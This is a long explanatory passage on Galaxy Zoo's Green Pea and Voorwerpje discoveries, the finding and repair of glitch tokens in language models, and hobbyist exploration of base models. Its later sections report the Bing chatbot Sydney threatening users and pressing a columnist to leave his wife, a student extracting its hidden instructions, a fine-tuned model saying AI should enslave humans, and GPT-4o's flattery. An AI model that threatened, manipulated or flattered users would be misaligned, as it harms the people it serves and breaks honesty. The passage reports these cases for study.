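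The masses are uncertain because the emission lines swamp the starlight that astronomers usually use to estimate a galaxy's mass. Cardamone and colleagues subtracted the lines from each spectrum and estimated the masses from the faint light that remained, assuming two generations of stars. Assuming a single young generation gave masses more than five times lower on average, which would make the growth even more extreme. They preferred the higher masses because similar galaxies nearby contain old stars as well as young ones.

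Green Peas interest astronomers because they resemble galaxies in the early universe. Galaxies that were bright in ultraviolet light formed about 40% of today's stars between redshifts of 1.9 and 3.4, roughly 10 to 12 billion years ago. They are so distant that even Hubble shows them as small and faint. The Peas are similar in size, low dust content and the strength of their emission lines, and they are close enough to study in detail. Cardamone and colleagues suggested that the Peas may be the last remnants of a once-common way of forming stars.

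The distant galaxies are on average somewhat heavier than Peas, contain fewer heavy elements and gather in the densest regions of space, whereas Peas have fewer neighbours than ordinary galaxies do. Cardamone and colleagues took this as a sign that smaller galaxies in emptier regions form their stars later, which would make the Peas late examples of an old process. That was a reasonable reading in 2009, but it rested on sparse imaging. Hubble had pictures of only five Peas, and the three known to be forming stars looked clumpy, as if they might be merging. A later Hubble programme took short exposures of objects that Galaxy Zoo volunteers had helped to choose. By May 2020, Keel reports, it had resolved all but one of the Peas it had observed into smaller structures.

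It is less clear how far the Peas are a separate class. They are a distinct group in the survey's pictures, but the width of a filter sets their range of redshifts, and Cardamone and colleagues noted that their method would miss similar galaxies nearer or farther away. They also thought the Peas might belong to a known, rather mixed category, the luminous blue compact galaxies. *Green Pea Galaxies and cohorts* (2010) places them in a wider class of luminous compact galaxies with strong emission lines. Starry nite had been collecting these galaxies in every colour since early 2008.

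### The hunt for more Voorwerps

While the Pea thread was growing, volunteers were also posting galaxies with oddly coloured clouds beside them. One of the earliest had a loop of gas some 16,000 light-years across on one side, and Schawinski named it the Teacup. If these clouds were like Hanny's Voorwerp, they could show whether other quasars had faded too. This time an astronomer, Keel, organised the search for what he called Voorwerpjes, or "little objects". *The Galaxy Zoo survey for giant AGN-ionized clouds* (Keel, Chojnowski and colleagues, 2011) describes the results.

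Keel and colleagues ran two searches at once. One covered galaxies with known active nuclei, but it would miss the most interesting clouds, those beside galaxies whose nuclei had faded so far that nobody had listed them as active. So Keel also posted a request on the forum, with pictures of confirmed clouds and of camera artefacts that looked like them, asking volunteers to report anything similar they saw while classifying. He went through the forum's other image threads himself.

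For the planned search, the team listed every galaxy with a redshift below 0.1 and signs of an active nucleus, including doubtful cases. The list had 18,116 galaxies (Keel later remembered 16,000). Proctor built the website for this search too. Over six weeks in 2009, 199 volunteers judged whether each galaxy had a cloud, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no". They cast about 200,000 votes, with at least ten for each galaxy and an average of 11.2. Seven people went through the whole list. The team counted a "yes" as one, a "maybe" as a half and a "no" as zero, and ranked the galaxies by the result.

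The criteria relied on [O III], the same emission line as for the Peas. At these shorter distances it falls in the g filter, so volunteers looked for clouds that were pure blue, or purple where red hydrogen light was mixed in. Redshift was limited to 0.1 because beyond that the line enters the gap between the filters. The cloud also had to lie outside the galaxy's normal spiral arms and rings, where young stars can produce similar colours.

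The team then removed false candidates in several steps:

- If the galaxy's spectrum showed a burst of star formation, they dropped it.
- They took a picture through a filter with no strong lines in it, scaled it to match the galaxy's starlight, and subtracted it from the g picture. A real cloud remained.
- They looked for pictures in which the three colours didn't quite line up. This can leave a purple haze around a bright nucleus, and several candidates had one.

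They kept the top 50 from the vote, because below that point no candidate survived the closer look.

A colour picture can't show what is making a cloud glow, so the best candidates needed spectra. Keel and his colleagues observed them for a week with a 2.1-metre telescope at Kitt Peak. They analysed the data before Bennert's group observed at Lick a month later, so that group could use the larger telescope there on the most promising galaxies. The tests were the same ones that had worked on Hanny's Voorwerp.

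In 19 galaxies, an active nucleus had ionized gas more than 33,000 light-years from the centre. At least 14 were colliding or merging with a neighbour, or had recently done so, which suggests that the gas was mostly debris from these encounters. Some of the 19, such as NGC 5252, were already well known.

Fourteen of the 19 turned up in both searches, two only in the vote and three only in the forum reports. Both searches used the same pictures and drew on the same community, and a bright cloud is easy to see in either, so the large overlap is weaker evidence that they missed almost nothing than it would be if they had been independent. One of the three forum-only finds matters more than the count suggests, because the galaxy had no earlier spectrum and so could not have been on the list of known active nuclei.

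### How many had faded

To estimate how many nuclei had faded, Keel and colleagues reused the energy comparison from Hanny's Voorwerp. For each galaxy, they took the minimum amount of ionizing light the cloud required and divided it by the galaxy's infrared output, which limits how much power dust could be hiding. A ratio above 1 suggests that dust hiding the nucleus cannot alone explain the cloud.

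The ratio ran from 0.02 to more than 12 and was above 1 in seven of the 19. The team claimed only that those seven are candidates for fading. An unusual arrangement of dust, or a nucleus with exceptionally strong ultraviolet light, could also produce a high ratio, although no known active nucleus behaves in the way required. In one respect the test was biased against finding fading, because some of the infrared light comes from ordinary star formation, and counting it as hidden power lowers the ratio.

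The clouds also give a rough idea of how long a nucleus stays bright. As with Hanny's Voorwerp, light that comes by way of the cloud arrives late, by

Δt = (r / c) × (1 − cos θ) / sin θ

where r is the distance between nucleus and cloud as it appears on the sky, c is the speed of light, and θ is the angle between the direction to the cloud and the direction to us. For a typical r of 65,000 light-years, a cloud level with the nucleus (θ = 90°) gives a delay of 65,000 years. The angle is usually unknown, and allowing it to vary by 50° either way stretches the range to between 25,000 and 175,000 years. Bright and apparently faded nuclei were present in roughly similar numbers, so a bright phase should last about as long as the delay. The paper gives 20,000 to 200,000 years. With 19 galaxies and one simple model it is only a rough estimate, but no other method of the time could reach changes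 this slow.

The searchers had most hoped to find a galaxy with a glowing cloud and no visible trace of activity at its centre, but none of the 19 fit that description. IC 2497, with its very weak nucleus, remained the most extreme case.

Later work has confirmed the sample and slowly added to it. *Ionizing spotlight of active galactic nucleus* (2023), a review, reports that Keel's group used Hubble images to trace the history of eight of the fading candidates, and that detailed maps of the gas support radiation, not shocks, as the source of the glow. In 2017 Zooniverse, the organisation that grew out of Galaxy Zoo, put the number of known Voorwerpjes at around 20. A volunteer, @Ghost_Sheep_SWR, had reported the latest one on Talk, the discussion system that replaced the forum. Keel has also found several by photographing galaxies through narrow filters centred on [O III], including, he notes,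 the first he had discovered himself. Most known examples are in the northern sky because the Sloan survey looked there, and *K-DRIFT Science Theme* proposes a similar search in the south.

### Who did which part

Volunteers took about six months to write the criteria for the Peas, from the first joke to starry nite's list. Astronomers then redrew the limits, using the volunteers' examples to decide where to put them. For the Voorwerpjes, Keel knew what he was looking for before he asked anyone to help. Volunteers spent six weeks judging pictures against his description.

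Part of the difference was whether the survey had already taken the necessary spectra. Its spectrograph took in a circle three arcseconds wide, enough to capture most or all of a Pea, so Nowell and starry nite could test candidates with existing data. When centred on the nucleus of a larger galaxy, the same circle misses a cloud tens of thousands of light-years away. For a Voorwerpje, someone had to point a telescope at the cloud itself, and only the professionals could get the time. Keel also had a permanent post, and Lintott later told him that he was probably the only team member who could have taken on the hunt, because a junior researcher would have risked too much if it had found nothing.

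Even with the spectra, the Pea hunters got stuck because they could not separate star formation from hidden active nuclei, work out masses, or be sure that professionals had overlooked the class. Nowell wrote afterwards that he could never have begun to write the paper. But the volunteers had time, and a few had useful skills. Proctor built the sorting tools for both projects. Elisabeth Baeten, one of the two most frequent posters in the Pea thread, was one of the seven people who looked at all 18,116 galaxies. Cardamone and colleagues thank ten volunteers by name as the "Peas Corps", including Baeten, Proctor and van Arkel.

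## How were glitch tokens found and explained?

Like the Green Peas, the first glitch tokens were found during other work. In January 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, at SERI-MATS, were developing a way to find the prompt that makes a language model most likely to produce a chosen word. Researchers do something similar with programs that recognise images. They start from a random picture and adjust its pixels a little at a time to maximise the probability the program assigns to a label such as "goldfish". The final picture shows which features the program has learned to associate with that label.

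Tokens can't be changed smoothly as pixels can, because they come from a fixed list with nothing between the entries. Rumbelow and Watkins therefore adjusted the tokens' embeddings, which are numbers, and kept steering the result back towards the embeddings of real tokens. This works only because tokens with similar embeddings have related meanings, which the pair checked with k-means clustering, a standard way of sorting points into groups. The user chooses the number of groups, k, and the program places k centres at random. It assigns each token to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its tokens (the centroid), and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing.

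Many of the groups made sense. To see what each one was about, Rumbelow and Watkins looked up the token nearest to its centroid, expecting a typical member. But over many runs they kept getting the same few strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Most of these tokens did not belong to the group whose centroid they were nearest to.

They first guessed that these tokens lay closest to the origin, the point where every number in the embedding is zero, but this was wrong. Their second guess, that the tokens were among the closest to the centroid, the average position of all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, held for two of the three models they checked. In GPT-J, tokens are on average 1.003 units from the centroid, while " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 units from it.

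A token in the middle of the cloud keeps turning up because it can be closer to a group's centroid than the group's own members typically are. Suppose that ordinary tokens all lie at distance 1 from the overall centroid, and that a group's centroid lies at distance r from it. The group's members are then typically √(1 − r²) from their own centroid, while a token in the middle of the cloud is r away. The middle token is closer whenever r is below about 0.71, which happens when the group is loosely packed. It can be close to the centres of many groups at once, though it can belong to only one.

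### The repeat test

Web searches for the strings turned up little, so Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT about them. Its bewildering answers led them to a simple test, asking a model to repeat the string. They wrote twelve versions of the request, which differed slightly in wording and quotation marks, and sent them to a GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions, with the temperature at 0. The failures took several forms:

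- **Evasion.** The model replied that it couldn't hear, or with lines such as "You are not authorized to access this information."
- **Substitution.** Besides "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT gave "reception" for " guiActiveUn" and "182" for " TheNitromeFan".
- **Insults and odd humour.** The string "StreamerBot" produced "You're a jerk", and "MpServer" produced "We are not amused."
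- **Spelling out something else.** Asked for "SpaceEngineers", the model spelled "S-I-N-G-U-R-I-D".
- **Varying answers.** " guiActiveUn" produced "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often, even at temperature 0.

They suspected that the variation came from rounding errors. When a model's two most likely next tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference in the arithmetic can change which one it picks. One commenter had seen the probabilities of likely tokens shift by about 1% from call to call even with ordinary prompts. If rounding errors were the cause, the glitch tokens probably exposed an instability that was always there.

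Rumbelow and Watkins put the whole vocabulary through the test, and automatic matching of the replies cleared all but a few thousand tokens. They split the rest into lists of 50 and asked ChatGPT to copy out each list, which left 374 tokens. They judged 241 of these "merely confused", since most were fragments that the models completed into words, such as "bsite", which became "website". They called the other 133 "truly weird", and later additions brought that list to 141. They admitted that the boundary between the two groups was fuzzy.

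Rumbelow and Watkins also tried 85 of the strange tokens on GPT-2 and GPT-J, using the copying pattern described earlier. The small GPT-2 copied 21% of them, the largest GPT-2 51% and GPT-J 20%. The same models copied 82% to 100% of random English words and 89% to 100% of nonsense strings. The results for nonsense strings rule out the idea that the models fail on anything unfamiliar. A model receives a nonsense string as several short, familiar tokens, but it receives " SolidGoldMagikarp" as one token that hardly ever appeared in its training data.

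This also explained why small changes to the prompt could make the problem disappear. A reader found that ChatGPT repeated "rawdownload" correctly when the prompt had no quotation marks around it. Watkins replied that without them the word follows a space, so the tokenizer splits it into two ordinary tokens, " raw" and "download". Directly after a quotation mark, it becomes a single token, number 30905, one of the glitch tokens.

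ChatGPT stopped showing the 2023 behaviour nine days after the first post. The GPT-3 models on OpenAI's test site were still as erratic as before then, but OpenAI has since withdrawn them. Nobody outside the company could see what had changed in ChatGPT. A new vocabulary would have been enough to stop the behaviour, and later GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models do use a different one, with about 100,000 tokens.

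### Where the strings came from

In their first post, Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that the text used to build the tokenizer differed from the text used to train the model. Many of the strings looked like pieces of shop websites, game logs and Reddit threads, which a cleaner training set might have left out. They could not check this because OpenAI had published neither dataset.

Commenters found the source of " SolidGoldMagikarp". One saw it in the code of a bot on GitHub, along with " TheNitromeFan", " RandomRedditorWithNo", " Smartstocks" and " Adinida". Others worked out that the bot updates a leaderboard for r/counting, a Reddit community whose members count upwards together, one number per comment. The leading members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments, so their usernames would have been frequent enough to become tokens, but comments containing only a number are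 an obvious thing to remove from training data.

Five glitch tokens match names on one leaderboard, so the link to r/counting is hard to doubt. It is less clear whether the names reached the tokenizer through Reddit itself or through copies of the leaderboard. The removal of the counters' comments from the training text is also an inference. ChatGPT gave numbers in place of two of the counters' names, which suggests that a few of their comments remained.

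Readers found that several other strings are names from modding code for the game Kerbal Space Program, and Watkins traced a group that includes "Mechdragon" and " Leilan" to the mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. A Bitcoin developer whose username was on the list guessed in a comment that OpenAI might have deliberately filtered out mentions of him. The strangest replies involved " petertodd", the name of another Bitcoin developer, and people still disagree about how much to read into them.

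Some later evidence indirectly supports the general explanation. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that many of the 141 tokens never occur in OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data containing 9 billion tokens. OpenWebText is not the text OpenAI used, but a string absent from 9 billion tokens of similar text was probably rare in the original.

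Three days before the first post, " SolidGoldMagikarp" had already come up in a thread called *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), where a participant described using it to tell models apart. The participants did not ask how many other tokens behaved like this, or why.

### Why the embeddings looked odd

The mismatch between the two bodies of text explains why the tokens were untrained, but not why untrained tokens should gather near the centroid. In the largest GPT-2 they are far from it: the average token is 1.84 units from the centroid, while " TheNitrome" is 3.32 units away, among the farthest of all. The tokens closest to the centroid are common words such as " It" and " That".

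Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that untrained embeddings stay close to their starting values, and that the models had different starting values. A commenter gave a more detailed account. GPT-2 uses one set of embeddings, known as tied embeddings, both to read the tokens in a prompt and to calculate the probability of each possible next token. The second use changes every token's embedding at every training step, even if the token doesn't appear in the text, because training lowers the probability of every token that isn't the right answer. Tokens that are never the right answer all change in the same way, so they drift together. GPT-J has a separate set of embeddings for each use, so the embedding it uses to read an absent token isn't changed this way and stays near its starting value.

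This account also explains why models struggle to repeat these tokens. To repeat a token, a model has to recognise it in the prompt and then produce it. A model that was never trained on the token can do neither, because it has no useful embedding for it and has learned never to output it. The commenter warned that the clustering might result from how OpenAI had trained GPT-2 and might not occur in GPT-3, where the two sets were believed to be separate. Nobody could check this because GPT-3's embeddings were unavailable.

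Another reader pointed to hubness, a general effect in spaces with many dimensions, where a few points are near neighbours of a great many others. Points close to the overall centre are the most likely to become these hubs. Like the geometry above, hubness explains why the strange tokens kept appearing next to unrelated groups, but it doesn't explain how they got to the centre.

None of these accounts explains particular answers. Nobody has shown why " SolidGoldMagikarp" became "distribute" rather than another word. It is also unclear why " newcom", an ordinary token that the models repeat without trouble, appeared in 15% of GPT-3's replies by Rumbelow and Watkins's estimate. GPT-2 and GPT-J showed no sign of this. A reader suggested that the training data included text processed by a crude program that cuts off word endings, which would turn "newcomer" into "newcom". Watkins answered that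 this could explain why the token existed but not why the model kept producing it.

### From a find to a search

Rumbelow and Watkins tested every token by prompting and read through many of the results themselves. One commenter proposed a program that would search for glitch tokens automatically, as software testers do for bugs. In 2024, Land and Bartolo built a program that does this. It ranks the tokens in a model's vocabulary by how suspect they are, then prompts the model with the top 2%.

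Before ranking, the program turns each token into text and the text back into tokens. If it doesn't get the original token back, no typed text can produce that token, and the program sets it aside as unreachable. It also sets aside tokens that contain only part of a character, since they can't go into a prompt. The final prompts are repetitive, and a normal token would be a very likely continuation of them. A token fails if its probability stays below 1% in all of them.

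The ranking relies on the commenter's account of training. Most models have separate embeddings for reading and writing, and for these the program measures the length of the reading embedding (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks a model's numbers slightly at every step unless training pushes them back, so the embedding of a token absent from the training data shrinks towards zero. Without weight decay, it usually stays at a small starting value.

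If a model has tied embeddings, the program takes some tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders reserved for later, and averages their embeddings into a reference vector u. It then calculates the cosine distance of every token's embedding e from that reference:

C = 1 − (e · u) / (|e| |u|)

C is 0 if the two point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. A low value means a token has drifted in the same direction as the unused ones. The method doesn't rely on where the centroid is, so the reversal in the largest GPT-2 doesn't affect it.

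Land and Bartolo could test the ranking on OLMo because its developers shared counts of how often each token had appeared in training. The ranking followed the counts closely, from tokens that had never appeared to those that had appeared billions of times. When they prompted the model with all 49,575 testable tokens, 191 failed. Of these, 175 were among the 993 tokens they had selected using the ranking, so prompting with only that 2% of tokens would have found about 92% of the failures.

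*How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) applies this idea in reverse, using the length of embeddings to estimate how often each of the 256 single-byte tokens appeared in a model's training data.

### What the search found

Land and Bartolo's main table covers 24 models. In total they prompted about 47,000 candidate tokens, of which about 11,200 failed. Every model had some failures, but three models (two versions of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 and the smaller of Google's Gemma models) accounted for about two-thirds of them. The number depends heavily on where the vocabulary came from:

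| Model | Where its vocabulary came from | Failed | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Built for GPT-2 | 67 | 999 |
| GPT-J | GPT-2 | 200 | 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | The model's own training text | 10 | 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 178 | 993 |
| Llama 3 8B | OpenAI's 100,000-token list, extended | 556 | 2,540 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | OpenAI's 100,000-token list, extended | 2,450 | 2,966 |

GPT-NeoX and OLMo use nearly the same vocabulary, but GPT-NeoX trained on the text that its vocabulary came from and had 10 failures, while OLMo trained on different text and had 178. Of the published results, this comparison is the closest to a controlled test of the mismatch between a vocabulary's source text and a model's training text. " SolidGoldMagikarp" also fits the pattern. It failed in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, which both borrowed GPT-2's vocabulary, but it was not among the confirmed failures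 in GPT-2 itself.

Matching the text doesn't remove every problem. The usual tokenizer keeps the intermediate pieces that it merges into longer tokens, so " TheNitrome" stays in the list because it is part of " TheNitromeFan", even though the text almost never contains it alone. The tokenizer can also give too much weight to a single document. Land and Bartolo traced several broken tokens in StarCoder2, a model for writing code, to individual files because its tokenizer sample is published. These files included a demonstration of long variable names in Java and a list of solutions to a word game that contained Swiss German words. *From Where Words Come* (2026) reran Land and Bartolo's program on StarCoder2 and attributes 44% of its under-trained tokens to variable names and parts of them.

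Changing how the tokenizer picks its rarest entries can help prevent glitch tokens. *MUTANT* (2025) describes two versions of a small Llama model whose vocabularies were built from the same text and shared the first 90% of their entries. One version filled the last 10% with more word fragments and the other with whole phrases. The version with phrases had far fewer tokens whose embeddings looked untrained, though this comparison did not test the models' behaviour.

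Land and Bartolo couldn't read the weights of closed models, but they could prompt them with tokens that had failed in open models with the same vocabulary. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of these tokens. GPT-4o had a new vocabulary with its own faulty tokens, several apparently from Chinese advertisements. Some candidate tokens caused failures in Anthropic's Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models. A token with strange content is not necessarily a glitch token. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) finds groups of ethically troubling words in one Qwen model that seem to have been too common in training, whereas glitch tokens are usually too rare.

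Google's Gemma team released a fix for a tokenizer error that Land and Bartolo reported. The Command R models, made by Land and Bartolo's own employer, contained more than 1,400 manually added emoji tokens that no input could produce.

### Two other ways to search

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, used a broader test, asking models to repeat a token, spell it with hyphens between the letters, and count its characters. A token counted as a glitch if the model failed any of the three. They tested 182,517 tokens across seven models with three vocabularies and found 7,895 glitch tokens. Misspellings and random characters were the most common results. In one example, a GPT-3.5 model correctly answered a question about the game studio Nitrome, but talked about curry dishes when the questioner left out the space in "The Nitrome".

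Their search program, GlitchHunter, relies on the clustering that had puzzled Rumbelow and Watkins. It links tokens whose embeddings are close together, splits the resulting network into densely connected groups, tests which groups contain glitch tokens, and repeats the process on those. It needed about 73% fewer queries than testing every token. Up to 99.44% of the tokens it reported were glitch tokens, but on average it found only 63.2% of all the glitch tokens.

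Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, looked for uncertainty in the model's output instead of a pattern in its embeddings. They asked the model to repeat a token and calculated the entropy of its prediction:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and p is the probability of each. Entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability, about 0.7 if the probability is split evenly between two tokens, and about 6.9 if it is split evenly among a thousand. To avoid running the model on the whole vocabulary, GlitchMiner calculates the entropy exactly for one token, along with how it would change if the embedding moved slightly, and uses this to estimate the entropy of the 32 nearest tokens. It tests the eight with the highest estimates, moves to the one with the highest entropy and starts again. To avoid false alarms, it counts a token as a glitch only if the model fails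 to repeat it with three different prompts.

Wu and colleagues compared the methods on ten models by counting how many of the first 1,000 tokens each method picked were real glitch tokens. GlitchMiner averaged 612, 10.5% better than the best earlier method, and was ahead in 90% of the comparisons. The gain is modest for a more complicated procedure, which suggests that patterns in the embeddings already reveal most of what a search can find.

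### Glitch tokens since 2025

The original test still works on newer models. In January 2025, Willison (2025) shared an exploration of two new Chinese models with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*. The prompt told the model to repeat the requested string and nothing else. The models sometimes mistook " Nameeee", with a leading space, for an emoji and sometimes for a mathematical expression.

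Automatic searches for under-trained tokens have existed since 2024, but *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) argues that developers seldom identify these tokens and calls for routine checks. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token of ten open models, including Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and GLM-4.7, and found glitch tokens in all ten. Their share of the vocabulary ranged from 11.86% in Qwen3.8-27B to 19.5% in an older Mistral model.

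These percentages do not show that the problem has grown since Land and Bartolo found that 0.1% to 1% of a typical vocabulary was severely under-trained. Tang and colleagues count a token if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or give its length, and they require an exact match. By this standard, 22,026 tokens are faulty in Llama 3.1 8B, whereas Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 in the closely related Llama 3 8B. Between 15% and 29% of the tokens on the new lists are there only because the model got their length wrong. Many of the others may reflect minor errors, such as leaving out the space at the start.

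The evidence for glitch tokens in current closed models is weak. Tang and colleagues write that the problem persists in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, citing two LessWrong posts and a user's bug report. The bug report describes GPT-6 repeating itself endlessly, which can have other causes.

### Repairing them from outside

Earlier repair methods change the model, by correcting its internal signals as it runs, editing embeddings or adding a small trained component. Companies are often reluctant to do this to a model they have already tested and released. *GlitchPatch* changes the input instead. A string that the model mishandles as one token can usually be split into several shorter tokens that it handles well. In one example, a model described "fortawesome" as a game about building forts, but correctly described an icon library when the user typed "fort awesome".

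Deleting the tokenizer's rule for building a glitch token can create more glitch tokens than it fixes. When Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, it fixed 36.8% of the glitch tokens but broke 9.7% of the normal ones, raising the total share of glitch tokens from 17.2% to 18.9%. The damage occurs because some deleted tokens are also steps in building longer ones. In Qwen3.8-27B, removing "rastructure" left the tokenizer unable to build "Infrastructure", which had worked perfectly.

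*GlitchPatch* leaves the tokenizer alone and replaces the faulty token after the tokenizer has finished. For each glitch token, it lists the ways of covering the same string with tokens that passed all three tests. A quick estimate picks the eight most promising, which then go through full tests. Any candidate that fails a basic check drops out, and the others receive a score:

U = (fixed / 12) − 2 × (broken / passed before) − 0.02 × (added tokens / 8)

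"Fixed" is the number of the 12 test prompts that failed before and now succeed, and "broken" is the number that succeeded before and now fail. If the original token passed 4 of the 12 prompts, and a replacement two tokens longer fixes 7 of the other 8 without breaking any, the replacement scores 0.578. If it also broke one of the original 4, its score would fall to 0.078, just above the minimum of 0.05. The program adds the best replacement to a table only if it also passes four new prompts. When the model is in use, the program only has to look up each token in that table.

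Across the ten models, this fixed 85.1% of glitch tokens on average, against 70.7% for the best method that changes the model, and cut the average share of glitch tokens from 14.88% to 2.27%. No normal token got worse, because the program never replaces normal tokens. The final tests were worded differently from the tests used to choose the replacements but covered the same three skills, so 85.1% probably overstates how well the fix works in everyday use.

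Other tasks give a better idea of the benefit. Tang and colleagues asked five models questions about things named by glitch tokens, and had them copy text and complete code that contained the tokens. Average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%, so about a third of the answers were still wrong. For 1,000 harmful requests with glitch tokens inserted, the share of unsafe responses fell from 23.4% to 6.1%, as judged by another language model that agreed with human raters 93% of the time.

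In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of the glitch tokens cannot be repaired this way, because they are single bytes or short pieces that nothing else in the vocabulary can replace. Each table also works for only one version of one model, so a developer has to rebuild it after any further training. Rebuilding took between about 20 minutes and two hours on eight graphics processors.

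## What have hobbyists and ordinary users noticed by talking to models?

Rumbelow and Watkins found most of their glitch tokens by sending a model the same request for every item in its vocabulary. Many other people explore language models with no fixed question. Some spend hours reading what a base model writes. Far more use a finished chatbot every day and notice when it starts to behave oddly.

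### Exploring a base model

Users explore a base model by writing the start of a document, such as a story, a forum thread or an interview, and letting the model continue it. Unless the temperature is 0, the same opening can lead to a different continuation every time.

*Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games*, an essay on gwern.net, compares text generation to a very wide tree, where each branch is a different way the text could continue. Most apps show only one branch. Players of AI Dungeon, a text game run by a language model, can erase a reply and go back, but they still see only the branch they are on. Showing the others would be expensive, because the program would have to generate a lot of text that players might never read.

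Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, proposed showing the tree to the user. They describe GPT-3 as a generator of many possible worlds and report on a writing tool that they built around this idea. The best-known program of this kind is Loom, which socketteer, in *loom*, describes as an experimental writing interface for GPT-3. It works as follows:

1. The user writes an opening.
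2. The program asks the model for several continuations, as many as the user chooses.
3. The user reads them, picks one, edits it if necessary, and asks for several continuations of that.
4. The program keeps everything, including the continuations that the user passed over, as a tree. The user can return to any point and branch off again.

Loom also lets the user click on a word in the generated text and step through other tokens the model might have produced there. A separate view plots the possible next tokens as blocks, and clicking on a block zooms in on what could follow it.

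Reading many branches makes rare behaviour easier to find. If something turns up in a fraction p of continuations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n continuations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A habit that appears in 1% of a model's continuations will almost certainly be absent from a single continuation, but it has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a hundred.

The drawback is selection. Somebody who picks the best of five continuations ten times in a row has chosen one path out of 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million. The result shows that the model can produce such a text, but it is very little evidence of how often the model would. Few explorers report how much text they discarded, though a careful one would.

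The practice has remained small. *Loom* (celeste, 2023), a version for the note-taking program Obsidian, has had about 6,300 downloads since May 2023. *textile*, a newer tool, builds the same kind of tree with current models, but several of those are available only as assistants.

### What janus reported

One of the most influential explorers of language models, who writes under the name janus, reports in *All of janus's Comments + Replies* that models can identify an author from the text alone. One example was a forum comment by the essayist Gwern.

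Jacob Pfau, another reader of the forum, replied that Gwern was an easy case, since he had written more than 11,000 comments there. But Pfau had run a rough test about a year earlier, in which he gave GPT-3 new tweets by randomly chosen accounts with over 10,000 followers and asked who had written them. The right name was among the model's top three guesses more than 10% of the time. After he tried to allow for tweets that mentioned their author's name or organisation, his best guess was still about 10%. Pfau was recalling an unpublished test in a comment, but the result is far above chance and gives the anecdote some support.

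It makes sense that models can identify authors, because the next word of a text is easier to predict with information about who is likely to be writing, what they know and what they want. This idea led janus to a more general claim.

### The claim in "Simulators"

In September 2022 janus, who had worked on the subject at the AI safety company Conjecture, published a long essay called "Simulators". According to janus, the title came to mind after many hours of playing with GPT models and was not a deliberate choice.

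GPT-3 didn't resemble the future AI that writers on AI safety had mostly imagined, a single agent pursuing a goal. It could write the words of a smuggler planning a route or a scientist testing a hypothesis, then drop either character when the scene changed. It could also write a hero and a villain with opposite aims in the same story.

The essay answers by separating the model, or simulator, from the characters it produces, or simulacra. It compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern people who have goals and rocks that have none, but don't share those people's goals. In the same way, a model trained to predict text can produce a character with any goal. As it gets better at prediction, it gets better at predicting foolish characters as well as clever ones. The essay calls this the prediction orthogonality thesis.

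The argument depends on how base models are trained. A base model learns only by predicting text that already exists, so it never acts on its own output during training and has no direct incentive to steer the text towards an outcome that suits it. The essay claims this only to the extent that training succeeds in producing a pure predictor.

To someone who knows language models well, the simulator idea may add little to saying that they predict the next token. Its defenders answer that "predicting the next token" makes the models' behaviour sound much simpler than it is, and that the simulator idea explains how planning and persuasion can appear in a system that nobody trained to do either.

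### What later work supported and corrected

Almost three months after the essay, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which plays one character, a helpful assistant. Research since then has mostly studied that character and how it changes.

The clearest support came from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without saying so. The model then unexpectedly gave hostile answers to some questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security. The code was equally insecure in both versions, so the difference lay in what sort of character would write it. Later in 2025, OpenAI researchers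 reported finding internal signals in a model that corresponded to a "toxic persona", and that turning these up or down changed the model's behaviour.

Other results show that the assistant is more than one character among many. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, had three open-weights models play hundreds of characters and recorded the models' internal activity. The characters differed mainly in how close they were to the default assistant. Conversations about coding kept the models near that default, while emotional conversations and discussions of what an AI is moved them away from it. Training had therefore given the models something like a home position, though they could still leave it. The essay's picture of interchangeable characters leaves out this home position.

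### Sydney

In February 2023, ordinary users saw a chatbot leave its intended character. Microsoft opened a preview of a chat feature in its Bing search engine on 7 February, and within days users were posting conversations in which the chatbot insisted on the wrong year, accused people of lying, or threatened them. It sometimes called itself Sydney. Kevin Liu, a student, got it to print Microsoft's hidden instructions, which showed that Sydney was an internal code name. On 16 February the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife.

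Anyone in the preview could get similar behaviour with enough patience, because it tended to appear in long conversations. On 15 February, Microsoft wrote that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model and that it sometimes copied the user's tone. Two days later the company limited each session to five questions, and the behaviour became much harder to reproduce. Microsoft has never published a fuller account of what in the model's training produced such an emotional character.

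Before the launch, Microsoft had tested a chat feature under the same code name in India, and in November 2022 a user complained on the company's own support forum that it was rude. The complaint evidently did not stop the launch.

### GPT-4o's flattery

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. At that scale, hundreds of people will see something that happens in one conversation in a million, and users will notice a change that affects most conversations.

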